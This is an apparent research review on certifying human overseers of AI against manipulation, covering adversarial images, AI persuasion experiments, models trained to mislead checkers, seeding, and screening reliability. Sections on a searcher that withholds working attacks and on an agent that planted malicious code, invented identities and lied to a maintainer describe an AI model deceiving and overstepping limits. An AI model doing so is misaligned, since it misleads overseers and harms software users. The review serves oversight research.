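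The choice of answers also affects how closely people and networks seem to agree. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people could reliably anticipate how a network would label pictures designed to fool it, including ones that look like television static. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, argue that the agreement is weak and depends on the pictures and the design of the experiment. One picture, which a network labels "volcano", contains a bright orange curve. They offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as alternatives, which share that feature, so that people could not find the network's answer by elimination. When an overseer has to choose from a fixed list of answers, whoever writes the list likewise has some influence over the result.

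People also differ in how they read the same picture. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) studies and manipulates these differences using pictures near the point where networks switch between labels. If an attacker can find pictures that one overseer reads differently from everyone else, tests on other people will not reveal those pictures.

### Biasing a judgement and corrupting a person

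The experiments provide some evidence that an attacker can cause an overseer to make wrong judgements, but almost none that an attacker can make an overseer less honest or cooperative.

Gaziv and colleagues could choose a wrong answer and get people to give it 60 per cent of the time with a single input, but the task was to identify an animal they had just glimpsed. Li and Yin's participants made decisions with more serious consequences, and the altered explanations made those decisions less fair on average. That is a weaker result than reliably obtaining a particular verdict on a particular defendant.

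None of these teams tried to turn anyone against their task. People the adversary misled were still trying to collect smiley faces or name the animal. The trust game comes closest, because players handed money to a trustee who was exploiting them, though they had misjudged the trustee rather than changed sides.

The lack of an example is only weak evidence that short inputs can't corrupt people, because these experiments weren't designed to find one. Gaziv and colleagues worked under a protocol that allowed no more than minimal risk to participants. A review board would have good reason to reject a study that searched for the message most likely to make a loyal employee betray their employer.

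Majority voting cancels out errors in different directions but amplifies a small bias that all the voters share, so an attacker may be able to swing a vote without corrupting anyone. If 1,001 people vote on a close question, and a subtle change to the input gives each of them an independent 52 per cent chance of choosing the attacker's answer, the majority will choose it about 90 per cent of the time.

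### Whether attacks will get stronger

Future attacks will probably be stronger, because the existing ones used modest tools. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan report in *Supplementary Information for Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* that their simulated people had between 3 and 10 recurrent units, the parts of the network that carry its memory. Gaziv and colleagues describe their results as lower bounds, because the networks only approximate human vision and a better model should reveal more. Both image teams got stronger effects by changing the network. When Veerabadran and colleagues asked people to compare altered pictures directly, people preferred the ones made with a newer type of network that relies more on shape. The search also takes little computing time. Gaziv's team could alter 100 pictures in five minutes on one graphics processor.

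Gaziv's team did not adapt its pictures to the individual. An attacker could do so by combining those pictures with Dezfouli's method of tracking each person's responses. Dezfouli's team trained its adversary on a stand-in for people, partly because training directly on people would take too long. The operator of a service with millions of users would have far less difficulty. An attacker could also use conversation. In a trial reported in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and Liu, 2025), manipulative AI agents moved people towards harmful choices.

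The experiments favoured the attacker in ways that real oversight need not. Participants were untrained, earned little and had no particular reason to suspect a trick. Most had to choose from a few answers and could not reply "I'm not sure", look again later or ask a colleague. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that people with more time may resist altered pictures because feedback in the brain can revise their first impressions. They say it is also possible that people with unlimited time are just as vulnerable, and that the networks of 2018 were too different from the brain to produce changes that would fool them. Gaziv's results with longer viewing make the second explanation more plausible, although eight-tenths of a second still leaves little time for reflection.

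A harder search can also backfire by finding flaws in the stand-in that people don't share. The stand-in learns from people under ordinary conditions, so its predictions are least reliable when the adversary pushes it into situations where it has seen no human choices. Dezfouli and colleagues kept their networks small to limit this problem. They propose testing the results on people, retraining the stand-in on their responses and searching again, which an attacker could also do.

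The doubts are strongest for a single short input. An algorithm can adjust a photograph in 150,528 places but a five-letter string in only five, and a tester can try all 12 million such strings on a stand-in anyway. The doubts are weaker for a long shift of such strings, because an attacker who controls the order can have an enormous number of sequences to search, even when each string is harmless on its own.

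## Language models as attackers, on people and on stand-ins

The attacks on choice games and photographs worked by adjusting rewards, shapes and pixels. Most of an overseer's queries would be text, which a language model can write, judge and revise in large quantities. *Artificial Influence* (2023) compares this ability to having a team of speechwriters and choosing the speech that seems most likely to sway the audience. A developer could use the same ability to look for attacks before anyone else does. How useful that search is depends on whether models can persuade people and how well they predict a particular person's answers.

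### Persuasion in conversation

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, each person rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, then rated it again. A typical conversation had six turns and lasted 14 minutes. Nobody knew whether their partner was a person or a machine. A control group chatted with a model about a topic unrelated to politics.

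The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement (points) | AI models' lead (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
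| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

A developer who hired debaters to attack an overseer would therefore be testing against weaker persuaders than the models anyone can rent.

In the fourth experiment, each person could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers who had worked for a fundraising firm raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and an AI model raised it by 21.3 pence.

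These effects are large for persuasion research, but an attack would have to work more reliably. Among people who began by opposing the proposal, 48 per cent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to a human. A change of mind was not necessarily a mistake, because the proposals had no agreed right answer. Most of the effect also wore off. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI models' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. However, an overseer may approve a plan within minutes of reading about it, before the effect has faded.

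By contrast, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled earlier studies that compared messages by models with messages by people, and found practically no difference in persuasiveness (0.02 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.048 to 0.093). The results varied widely between studies, possibly because the models had more room to write in some than in others.

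### What a short list takes away

In Hackenburg and colleagues' first experiment, the debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about a minute and a half over each, while the AI models wrote 294 words in less than a second. In the second experiment, the researchers held some of the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed. They also gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The coached debaters still trailed the unrestricted models by 4.1 points, but they tied with the restricted models.

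The restriction cut the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 to about 12 per conversation. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in how persuasive the groups were.

An earlier and larger project supports the same conclusion. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with 76,977 people on 707 political issues. Models persuaded best when told to supply facts and evidence, which moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Conversation was more persuasive than a single 200-word message, by 41 per cent with one model and 52 per cent with another, which implies that the messages alone moved people about seven points.

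| What people read | Words from the AI | Shift in agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unrestricted conversation (2026) | about 1,900 | about 14 points |
| Conversation at human length and speed (2026) | about 350 | about 10 points |
| One message (2025) | 200 | about 7 points |
| One ten-word query | 10 | not tested |

The word counts for conversations are the average message length multiplied by the average number of turns. The rows do not form a proper curve, because the two projects used different models and issues. Still, the shortest text has about a tenth as many words as the longest and about half the effect, which suggests that persuasion does not shrink in proportion to length.

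None of these persuasion studies tested a single line of text or a choice from a fixed menu, so they don't show how easily Saunders's low-bandwidth overseer could be persuaded. A ten-word query has room for perhaps one claim and no room to answer an objection. That is a good reason to expect much weaker effects, but these studies can't confirm it.

A short list also does not keep out falsehoods, since a false statement such as "The tariff became law in 1928" can be as short as the true one. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people thought their partner had lied. False claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as true ones. In the 2025 project, the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions made 22 claims per conversation, and 30 per cent of them were inaccurate, compared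 with an average of 16 per cent. The false claims were apparently a by-product of persuasion, since one model that was told to make things up made more false claims but persuaded people no better. An overseer who sees a single statement has nothing to check it against and would depend on whoever supplied it.

In 2025, giving the models information about the individual reader added only 0.43 points on average, and never more than one point. This is mildly encouraging for a developer who has to test on people other than the overseer, because if arguments work about equally well on most readers, tests on one group give some evidence about another. It is equally possible that those models used the information poorly.

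### Wrong answers that look right

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to count people's wrong judgements, which persuasion experiments can't do because political attitudes have no answer key. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is a common way to train a model. Developers build a program that imitates human ratings, then train the model to produce answers that the program rates highly. Wen and colleagues asked people to check answers that a model gave before and after this training. Some checkers judged answers to questions about a long passage, and others judged whether a computer program was correct.

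| Task | Checkers | Time per answer | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, with ratings specific to the task | 35 | 3 minutes | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, with general-purpose ratings | 35 | 3 minutes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 10 | 10 minutes | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models hardly improved at the tasks themselves. After training, they defended wrong answers about the passages with made-up or selective evidence. Their faulty programs became harder to read but passed the small tests that the checkers wrote.

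Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later attributed much of the experiment's result to faults in the training code. The rating program was never given the passage that a question was about. The model was given so little of it that, in about 87 per cent of cases, the text it had was not enough to settle the answer, so it could learn only to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues repaired one of the two reading set-ups and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent. They did not repeat the tests on people. Wen and colleagues had defended the missing information as part of the design, arguing that human judges often work with limited information too.

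The criticism weakens the claim that ordinary training teaches models to mislead, but the result still matters for an overseer's security. The checkers approved more wrong answers, whatever had produced those answers, and an attacker could deliberately reward a model for sounding right regardless of truth in order to mislead hurried readers. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), far more than most people can read in three minutes. An overseer whose inputs were limited to ten words could at least read the whole input.

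### Searching with a stand-in

A tester can search texts much as Dezfouli's team searched choice games. A stand-in scores candidate queries, the overseer or someone similar answers those with the highest scores, and the tester retrains the stand-in on the answers. In open conversation, a model's advantage comes largely from how much it can write, but on a fixed list both attacker and tester can only choose among existing queries. A computer that scored 100 queries a second would get through 10⁸ of them in under 12 days, so the tester would have time to score them all, and the search's success would depend on how accurate the scores were.

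In the 2025 persuasion project, Hackenburg and colleagues tested how much such scores help. They trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the reader's opinion. At each turn, another model generated 12 or 20 replies, and software sent the one with the highest score. Choosing replies this way increased the shift in opinion by 2.3 points with open models. A small Llama model rose from about six points to about nine, matching a much larger commercial model. With commercial models the average gain was only 0.6 points, possibly because their candidate replies were so similar.

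Choosing the best of 12 applies at most 3.6 bits of selection pressure, so seven turns apply at most 25 bits. That would be enough to exhaust the protection that 10⁸ clean random tests can offer. In practice, this selection shifted opinion by one to three points for most models, or less. The limit in bits is for an attacker who scores candidates perfectly, and real attackers score them imperfectly.

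Retraining the stand-in is difficult if the overseer is good. Every conversation in the persuasion project produced a shift on a 100-point scale, so the scoring model could learn from each one. An overseer who never fails produces only passes, which give the stand-in little to learn from. A tester could instead record hesitation or stated confidence, and steer the search towards queries that leave the overseer unsure. But those queries may not be the ones that cause errors. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, the checkers approved more wrong answers with complete confidence after the training than before it.

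### How well a model predicts a person

Researchers have tested stand-ins for people in two relevant ways. Some give a model a lot of information about one person and ask it what that person would answer. Others ask a model whether a particular argument changed somebody's mind.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, took the first approach. Each "digital twin" was a language model given one person's answers to more than 500 questions on topics such as personality, reasoning and economic choices. The researchers then asked the twins and the people new questions, measuring 164 outcomes across 19 studies. They scored each prediction by its distance from the person's actual answer. On a scale from 1 to 7, for example, predicting 6 for someone who answered 5 scores 0.833.

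| What the model knew about the person | Average accuracy | Average correlation with people's answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Giving the twins hundreds of a person's answers made them barely more accurate than giving them demographic facts such as age, income and politics. The answers did help the twins tell people apart, though the correlation was weak, at 0.2. Two earlier projects had reported much better results, with models 85 and 88 per cent as accurate as people are at reproducing their own answers. Peng and colleagues point out that those projects relied on well-known surveys and experiments, which the underlying models may have seen in training.

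They list "hyper-rationality" among the distortions. This is the worst kind of error for a tester, because a stand-in that reasons better than the person will give low scores to the queries that exploit the person's lapses.

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) took the second approach. It used the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, where people post an opinion and mark any reply that changes it. The researchers assembled 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one reply that had changed the poster's view and one that had not. Eight language models, including GPT-5.5, played the poster and judged each reply separately. They were wrong 41 to 46 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing.

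Replies with material that was not in the original post were more likely to persuade people and less likely to persuade the models. The models also agreed with one another considerably more than any of them agreed with people, so two models from different companies may miss the same attacks. Some of the errors may be noise, since a reply that persuaded one poster might not have persuaded another, but noise can't easily explain the agreement among the models.

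The kind of error matters as much as the error rate. GLM-4.7 accepted only 38 per cent of the replies that had worked, so a tester who relied on it would have thrown away most of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted 84 per cent of the replies that had worked but also 75 per cent of those that had failed, so it would have saved the tester hardly any work.

A stand-in can do better when the task is narrow and the tester knows how the person does it. Wen and colleagues noticed that their programming checkers mostly ran a few simple tests, so their stand-in was a crude rule that approved any program that passed the two simplest tests available. Its verdicts correlated with the checkers' ratings at 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 between checkers. An overseer who compares two dates is closer to this case than to a Reddit debate, which favours using restricted overseers.

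### What an imperfect stand-in is worth

A stand-in that is only slightly better than chance can still help, because the tester needs it only to rank the queries, not to classify each one. Suppose a list of 10⁸ queries contains one attack. The stand-in scores the whole list, and the overseer spends a year answering the 240,000 queries with the highest scores. Suppose also that the scores of attacks and of harmless queries follow two bell curves of equal width. The stand-in's accuracy is the share of queries it would classify correctly in an even mix of attacks and harmless queries.

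| Accuracy of the stand-in | Chance that the overseer sees the attack | Gain over random choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.24% | none |
| 59% | 0.9% | 4 times |
| 66% | 2.3% | 10 times |
| 80% | 13% | 53 times |
| 90% | 40% | 166 times |
| 99% | 97% | about 400 times |

The second row corresponds to the best model in Chen and colleagues' comparison. Christiano assumed that selection would find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling, and on these assumptions a fairly mediocre stand-in reaches the bottom of his range. His guess therefore seems a reasonable estimate of how much labour a search can save, but it gives much less support to a claim that the list is clean. A year's work with a stand-in that is right 80 per cent of the time would still miss the attack about seven times in eight.

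The bell curves are generous, too, because they assume that the attack is of a kind the stand-in has learned to recognise.

### When the search finds nothing

Developers of AI systems face the same question when their own testers fail to break a safeguard. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's approach. Shah and colleagues consider it naive to infer from the testers' failure that outsiders can't misuse the protected model either, because an outsider may put in much more effort. To compensate, they propose giving the testers extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, or safeguards that the developer has deliberately loosened. They also want the testers to work separately from the people who built the defence, so that the two groups are less likely to share blind spots.

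Both ideas apply to a human overseer. The testers could see all of the person's past answers, which an attacker would normally lack, or could submit their queries at the end of a long shift. If their search still fails, the result covers attackers somewhat stronger than the testers, though it is hard to say how much stronger. Shah and colleagues write that current methods can measure how difficult it is to get past a model's safeguards, but that more research is needed to relate this difficulty to the overall risk.

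Attackers also improve while the certificate stays the same. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people 3.5 points further than the August 2024 version. The researchers treat the two versions as equal in size and attribute the difference to later training. They estimate that ten times the computing power would add only 1.6 points. A tester who had searched with the August version and found no successful attack would have faced a stronger persuader within eight months, without a new generation of hardware as a warning sign.

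When the list of inputs is fixed, an attacker becomes stronger by predicting the overseer's answers better. An attacker can do this without a larger model by watching the overseer work for a year, which would provide about 240,000 real answers, perhaps more than the testers had.

Shah and colleagues expect AI capabilities to grow without large sudden jumps relative to the computing power and research that go into them. If so, a developer could repeat the search whenever a noticeably better model appears, and plan for the next few steps instead of every conceivable attacker. But Shah and colleagues see no fundamental barrier to AI systems surpassing human level, and they do not rely on human overseers alone for sufficiently powerful systems.

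How much a failed search should change a tester's mind depends on its catch rate, the probability that it would have found an attack if the list contained one. If a tester starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that the list contains an attack, a failed search with a catch rate of 80 per cent should lower that to 17 per cent. With a catch rate of 20 per cent, it should fall only to 44 per cent. The tester can't work out the catch rate from the failed search alone.

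### Planting known weaknesses

Seeding is a way to estimate the catch rate. The developer leaves some queries on the list that are known to mislead the overseer, doesn't tell the searchers which ones they are, and counts how many the searchers find. Suppose there are 20 seeds and the searchers find 16 of them, along with four previously unknown attacks. The estimated catch rate is 80 per cent, so the list probably contained about five unknown attacks, and about one is still there.

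If the searchers find the same 16 seeds and nothing new, they would have had a one-in-five chance of missing a single hidden attack, and a one-in-25 chance of missing both if there were two. These figures are rough because, with only 20 seeds, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 56 to 94 per cent. Even finding all 20 would show only that the rate is above 86 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

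The calculation assumes that hidden attacks are as easy to find as the seeds. They are probably harder, because somebody has already found the seeds. If the searchers catch 80 per cent of the seeds but only 10 per cent of the hidden attacks, the list could contain 28 hidden attacks and the searchers would still have a 5 per cent chance of finding none. A developer can make the test more realistic by using seeds of very different kinds and reporting the catch rate for each kind, which would show, for example, whether the searchers find every misleading number but few misleading phrases.

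Seeds can also be scarce, because they have to be queries on which this overseer actually fails, and a careful person may have supplied only a handful. The developer could instead build a weakness into a copy of the stand-in and see whether the search finds it. This measures how well the search explores the stand-in, but not how well the stand-in resembles the person.

No experiment has produced a text that reliably turns someone against their task, so a search for corrupting texts has no seeds to start from. If the list does contain such a text, nobody has measured how likely a search is to find it.

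### A searcher that keeps its finds

Seeding also assumes that the searchers report what they find. An AI system that searches for attacks on an overseer may be the system that the overseer will later supervise, or one closely related to it. If it had aims that supervision would frustrate, it would gain more by withholding a working attack than by reporting it. If it could recognise the seeds, it might report those and withhold the rest. This deception would give the developer a high estimate of the catch rate.

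A bounded list partly limits this danger because the searcher doesn't control which queries are considered. Ordinary software can go through the whole list and record the searcher's score for each query. To hide a dangerous query, a dishonest searcher would have to give it a low score, and the developer can check for suspiciously low scores. For example, the developer can have a second model from a different source score the same list, then show the overseer every query on which the two models disagree.

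Two searchers that work independently also provide an estimate of how many attacks remain, without any seeds. If one finds ten attacks and the other finds eight, and four are the same, the second has found four-tenths of what the first found. Its eight finds are then probably about four-tenths of the total, which makes 20. Together they have found 14, so about six remain. If the searchers tend to miss the same attacks, their finds will overlap more than independent searchers' would, and the estimate will be too low. The agreement between models that Chen and colleagues observed makes this likely when both searchers are language models. The method gives no estimate if neither searcher finds anything.

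Showing the overseer a random sample of the low-scoring queries is the check that depends least on any model. It catches a stand-in that is wrong about a whole class of queries, whether through error or deceit, but not one that hides a single query. Even if none of 3,000 sampled queries turned out to be an attack, the rule of three would still allow almost 100,000 attacks in a list of 10⁸ queries.

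## How human checkers behave under repeated testing and at work

All the methods so far record an overseer's answer to a query and assume that the same person would answer the same way later. Nobody has tested this assumption on an overseer with a bounded list of inputs. But researchers have retested fingerprint examiners and radiologists on cases they had already judged, and airports and employers send their staff fake threats to see who notices.

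### Experts who judge the same case twice

Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, retested 72 fingerprint examiners about seven months after an earlier test. The researchers gave each examiner 25 pairs of prints from the first test without saying that the examiner had seen them before. Each pair contained a mark like those found at crime scenes and a clear print from a known finger. The examiner could declare a match, rule one out or call the evidence inconclusive.

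Examiners repeated 89 per cent of their matches and 90 per cent of their exclusions. For comparisons they rated difficult, both figures fell to about 70 per cent. Most changed decisions became "inconclusive", so outright reversals were uncommon.

Little of this inconsistency built up over the seven months. In the first test, examiners sometimes saw the same crime-scene mark twice, typically a week apart. Their two decisions about whether it was clear enough to identify someone matched 92 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent after seven months. Retesting an overseer every month would therefore not remove the variation, because most of it appears within days.

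The examiners were much less likely to repeat an error than a correct answer. When they looked again at 226 matching pairs that they had wrongly excluded, they repeated the error on 30 per cent of them. They repeated none of the four false matches. A tester who suspects that a query misleads an overseer will want to confirm it by showing them the query again. With these examiners, the tester would have dismissed 70 per cent of the wrong exclusions as accidents.

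The errors came from difficult prints, and a deliberate attack might work more consistently. But an attacker who can send the same query repeatedly doesn't need it to work every time. If a query has a 30 per cent chance of working on each independent attempt, it has a 97 per cent chance of working at least once in ten attempts.

The unstable decisions were concentrated on particular pairs. Leaving aside wrong exclusions, examiners agreed unanimously on 257 of 389 matching pairs in the first test. On the retest, someone changed their decision on only two of those 257. A developer could show each query to several people and keep only those they all agree on. This would make the answers steadier, but it would remove the hard queries and keep any that everyone got wrong in the same way.

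Radiologists also sometimes read the same scan differently the second time. In *Inter- and intraobserver variation between radiologists*, four radiologists each read 65 lung scans twice, and their two readings differed on 11 to 21 scans (17 to 32 per cent). *Interobserver and Intraobserver Agreement of Sonographic BIRADS Lexicon* reports steadier results for breast ultrasound. Two observers scored 0.64 and 0.83 for agreement with their own earlier classifications, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

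### How inconsistency multiplies the tests

If an attack works only some of the time, one good answer doesn't show that the query is safe. The number of good answers needed depends on how often the attack works. Going through 10⁸ queries even once takes 417 working years.

| Chance that the attack works on one viewing | Viewings for a 95% chance of seeing it work | Working years for 10⁸ queries |
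| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 5 | 2,083 |
| 30% | 9 | 3,750 |
| 10% | 29 | 12,083 |

The viewings also have to be far enough apart that the overseer doesn't remember their last answer. Nine viewings at Ulery's interval of seven months would take nearly five years.

Fatigue adds to the number of cases to test if an overseer answers differently at the end of a shift. Norman Mackworth (1948) had people watch a pointer for two hours and report when it made an unusually long jump. They missed more of the jumps after the first half-hour.

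Short sessions may make fatigue easier to control. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016) ran a trial with nearly 1.2 million women whose mammograms were each read by two people. In half of the trial, the second reader went through each batch in the opposite order, so that the two wouldn't be tired on the same cases. Readers found cancer at practically the same rate either way, in 0.88 per cent of women with opposite orders and 0.87 per cent with the same order. The typical batch was only 35 cases, so a developer who keeps sessions short may be able to leave fatigue out of the test plan. The result may not apply to someone who answers 960 queries a day.

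Order matters over much shorter periods. Manassi and colleagues (2021), in *Serial Dependence in the Perceptual Judgments of Radiologists*, asked radiologists to judge the shapes of simulated lesions. The radiologists' judgements leaned towards the shapes in the previous one or two images. A developer can't test every query after every other query, but could sort the possible preceding queries into ten kinds and test each query after each kind.

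Because these requirements multiply, getting nine answers to a query at each of three points in the shift and after each of ten kinds of earlier query takes 270 answers. An overseer who answers 240,000 queries in a year would complete the tests for fewer than 900 different ones. The all-pairs method would reduce the total to 90 answers per query by rotating the point in the shift instead of testing every combination, which would allow about 2,700 different queries a year.

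Every new overseer then needs a separate set of tests. When examiners in Ulery's study rechecked non-matching fingerprints, they disagreed with their own earlier decisions about 70 per cent as often as they disagreed with one another, so much of the apparent difference between two people is each person's own inconsistency. Wrong exclusions were an exception, as some examiners made far more of them than others. A second examiner would have caught an estimated 81 per cent of these errors, compared with 70 per cent when the original examiner looked again.

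A developer also has to choose carefully how to measure agreement between overseers. If two people each flagged 4 per cent of cases at random, they would still agree on 92 per cent, because both would pass nearly everything. Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, compared four measures of agreement on the mammograms of 401,682 women in the English screening programme. Most queries on an overseer's list would presumably be harmless too, so a high rate of agreement could be very weak evidence that overseers agree on the harmful ones.

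### Threats that hardly ever appear

Checkers are more likely to miss threats they seldom see. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when one picture in 100 did.

Some of those misses may have happened because people pressed the wrong key. When Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let people correct their previous answer, the effect largely disappeared. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that in a harder search of simulated baggage, people still missed many rare targets even when they could correct themselves.

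The best evidence from ordinary work comes from a hospital's breast screening service. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into its workload over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half the women had cancer, they missed 12 per cent.

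Testers would naturally fill a session with suspected attacks to save time, but this may make an overseer look much better than they will be at work. Testing with rarer threats takes much longer. If half the queries are threats, an overseer needs 200 queries to face 100 threats, which takes an hour and 40 minutes at 30 seconds per query. At one threat in 100, it takes 83 hours, and at one in 10,000, more than four working years.

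Wolfe and colleagues explain the effect mainly as a change in how much evidence people want before they report a threat. This suggests a remedy, which they tried on 125 newly trained US airport screeners in a 2013 study. The screeners checked a short block of bags, half of which contained a threat, and received feedback on each answer. They then detected more threats when threats became rare again. An overseer could do a similar warm-up before each shift. The certificate would then have to list the warm-up as a condition, because the overseer's test result might not hold without it.

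### Fake threats at the airport

Airports use a technique called threat image projection to test screeners while they work. The X-ray machine adds an image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a passenger's real bag. If the screener reports a threat, they see a message that the item was fictional. If they let the bag through, they see a message identifying what they missed.

Threat image projection, which shows screeners fictional threats while they work, solves two problems of laboratory tests. The screener doesn't know which bags are tests, and the fictional items make threats less rare. But each screener sees only a limited number of these items, so one who catches 80 of 100 could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 71 to 87 per cent. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) therefore recommends combining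 data over time before judging a screener. It also recommends a large, representative image library, since a screener may do well only because the items are easy.

Covert tests cover the whole checkpoint, because undercover testers try to carry mock weapons or explosives past both the scanners and the staff. In 2015, ABC News reported that testers from the US Department of Homeland Security had succeeded in 67 of 70 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the checkpoints' true chance of stopping such a tester was somewhere between 1 and 12 per cent.

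The two kinds of test can give very different results for the same screener. The X-ray machine's test uses items from a library, while a covert tester can look for the weakest point in the procedure, which may be a body search or a badly placed scanner. A failed covert test might have nothing to do with the person watching the X-ray screen. The department keeps the details secret, so outsiders can't tell which part of the checkpoint failed.

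### Fake emails at a hospital

Phishing emails try to trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. In 2023, UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre in California, sent simulated phishing emails to its staff. Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed eight months of results for 19,789 employees in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*. Each employee received one simulated email a month, and the centre used ten different emails. One group got no training after a failure, and four other groups each got a different kind.

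In the first month, 9.7 per cent of employees clicked. By the eighth month, 56 per cent had clicked at least once. About half of those who passed the first test therefore failed a later one, and hundreds of people avoided seven emails before falling for the eighth.

The centre would have gained little by dismissing everyone who failed early. On average, employees clicked on about 12.7 per cent of the emails. If they had all been equally likely to click, around 65 per cent would have clicked at least once, not far above the actual 56 per cent. Some employees were more careful than others, but most of the failures didn't come from a small group of careless people.

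The choice of email affected the click rate far more than training did. Only 1.8 per cent of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while 30.8 per cent clicked on one about a change to the vacation policy. A tester who used only the first message would have underestimated the click rate for the second by a factor of 17. A message about enrolling in benefits, a subject similar to vacation policy, had a click rate of 7.6 per cent. In *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf (2026) say that reports of attacks on AI systems should state the attacker's abilities, the success rate and the conditions for repeating the result, and a report on human overseers needs at least as much detail.

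Training reduced the average click rate by 1.7 percentage points. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds. Annual security training had no detectable effect, no matter how recently employees had completed it. Ho and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which improvements in security quiz scores disappeared after four or five months, and one in which they disappeared after a month.

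Clicking a link in a crowded inbox takes less thought than judging whether a plan is safe, so these rates don't carry over to an overseer. The failure to predict who would click next month is more relevant, because certifying an overseer requires the same kind of prediction.

| Programme | What a good result supports | How long it remains useful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fictional X-ray images | The screener detects a stated share of the items in the library | Testers need to combine data over time, so part of the evidence is already old |
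| Covert checkpoint tests | The checkpoint stopped this team's methods on those days | Until the staff, equipment or attackers' methods change |
| Simulated phishing | A stated share of employees avoided one particular email | Hardly at all for an individual, since the next email may be more convincing |

Airports and hospitals use these programmes to keep testing people continuously after they have passed. An overseer could work under the same arrangement, with occasional test queries mixed into the real ones. The developer would then have a recent estimate of the overseer's error rate instead of a permanent certificate.

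### An AI agent and a software maintainer

In July 2026, an AI agent tried to mislead a real human checker. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well AI agents could solve a hacking challenge. It had given them internet access and switched off filters that normally block such work. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), one agent, running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, proposed a change containing malicious code to a public software project.

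SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that a Mythos 5 agent mistakenly concluded that infecting a software project would help it complete a challenge. The agent researched the project's maintainers and invented identities to put pressure on one of them. Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student, noticed the malicious code and posted a public warning. The agent edited the code, argued with him and used a second account to pose as a user who had reviewed the change and found it useful.

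Demir began to doubt his conclusion. He then ran the code in an isolated environment, examined it with an AI model's help and confirmed that he had been right. The maintainer refused the change. According to Reuters' *How a Texas student blew the whistle on a rogue AI*, Demir had believed he was arguing with a human because the other side was clearly lying to him.

One refusal is very little evidence of how often maintainers would refuse. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, a single success rules out only a failure rate above 95 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Someone else had also warned the maintainer, so this was not a test of one person working alone. AISI writes that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

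The incident is also a poor measure of how often agents attempt unsanctioned actions, because most of the 19 that AISI found came from one sustained effort by a single agent. The actions occurred in 10 of 122 runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. AISI can't yet say how likely this behaviour is elsewhere, or when the agent realised that its actions affected the real world. Arghire (2026) reported in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that Anthropic later called the behaviour severe.

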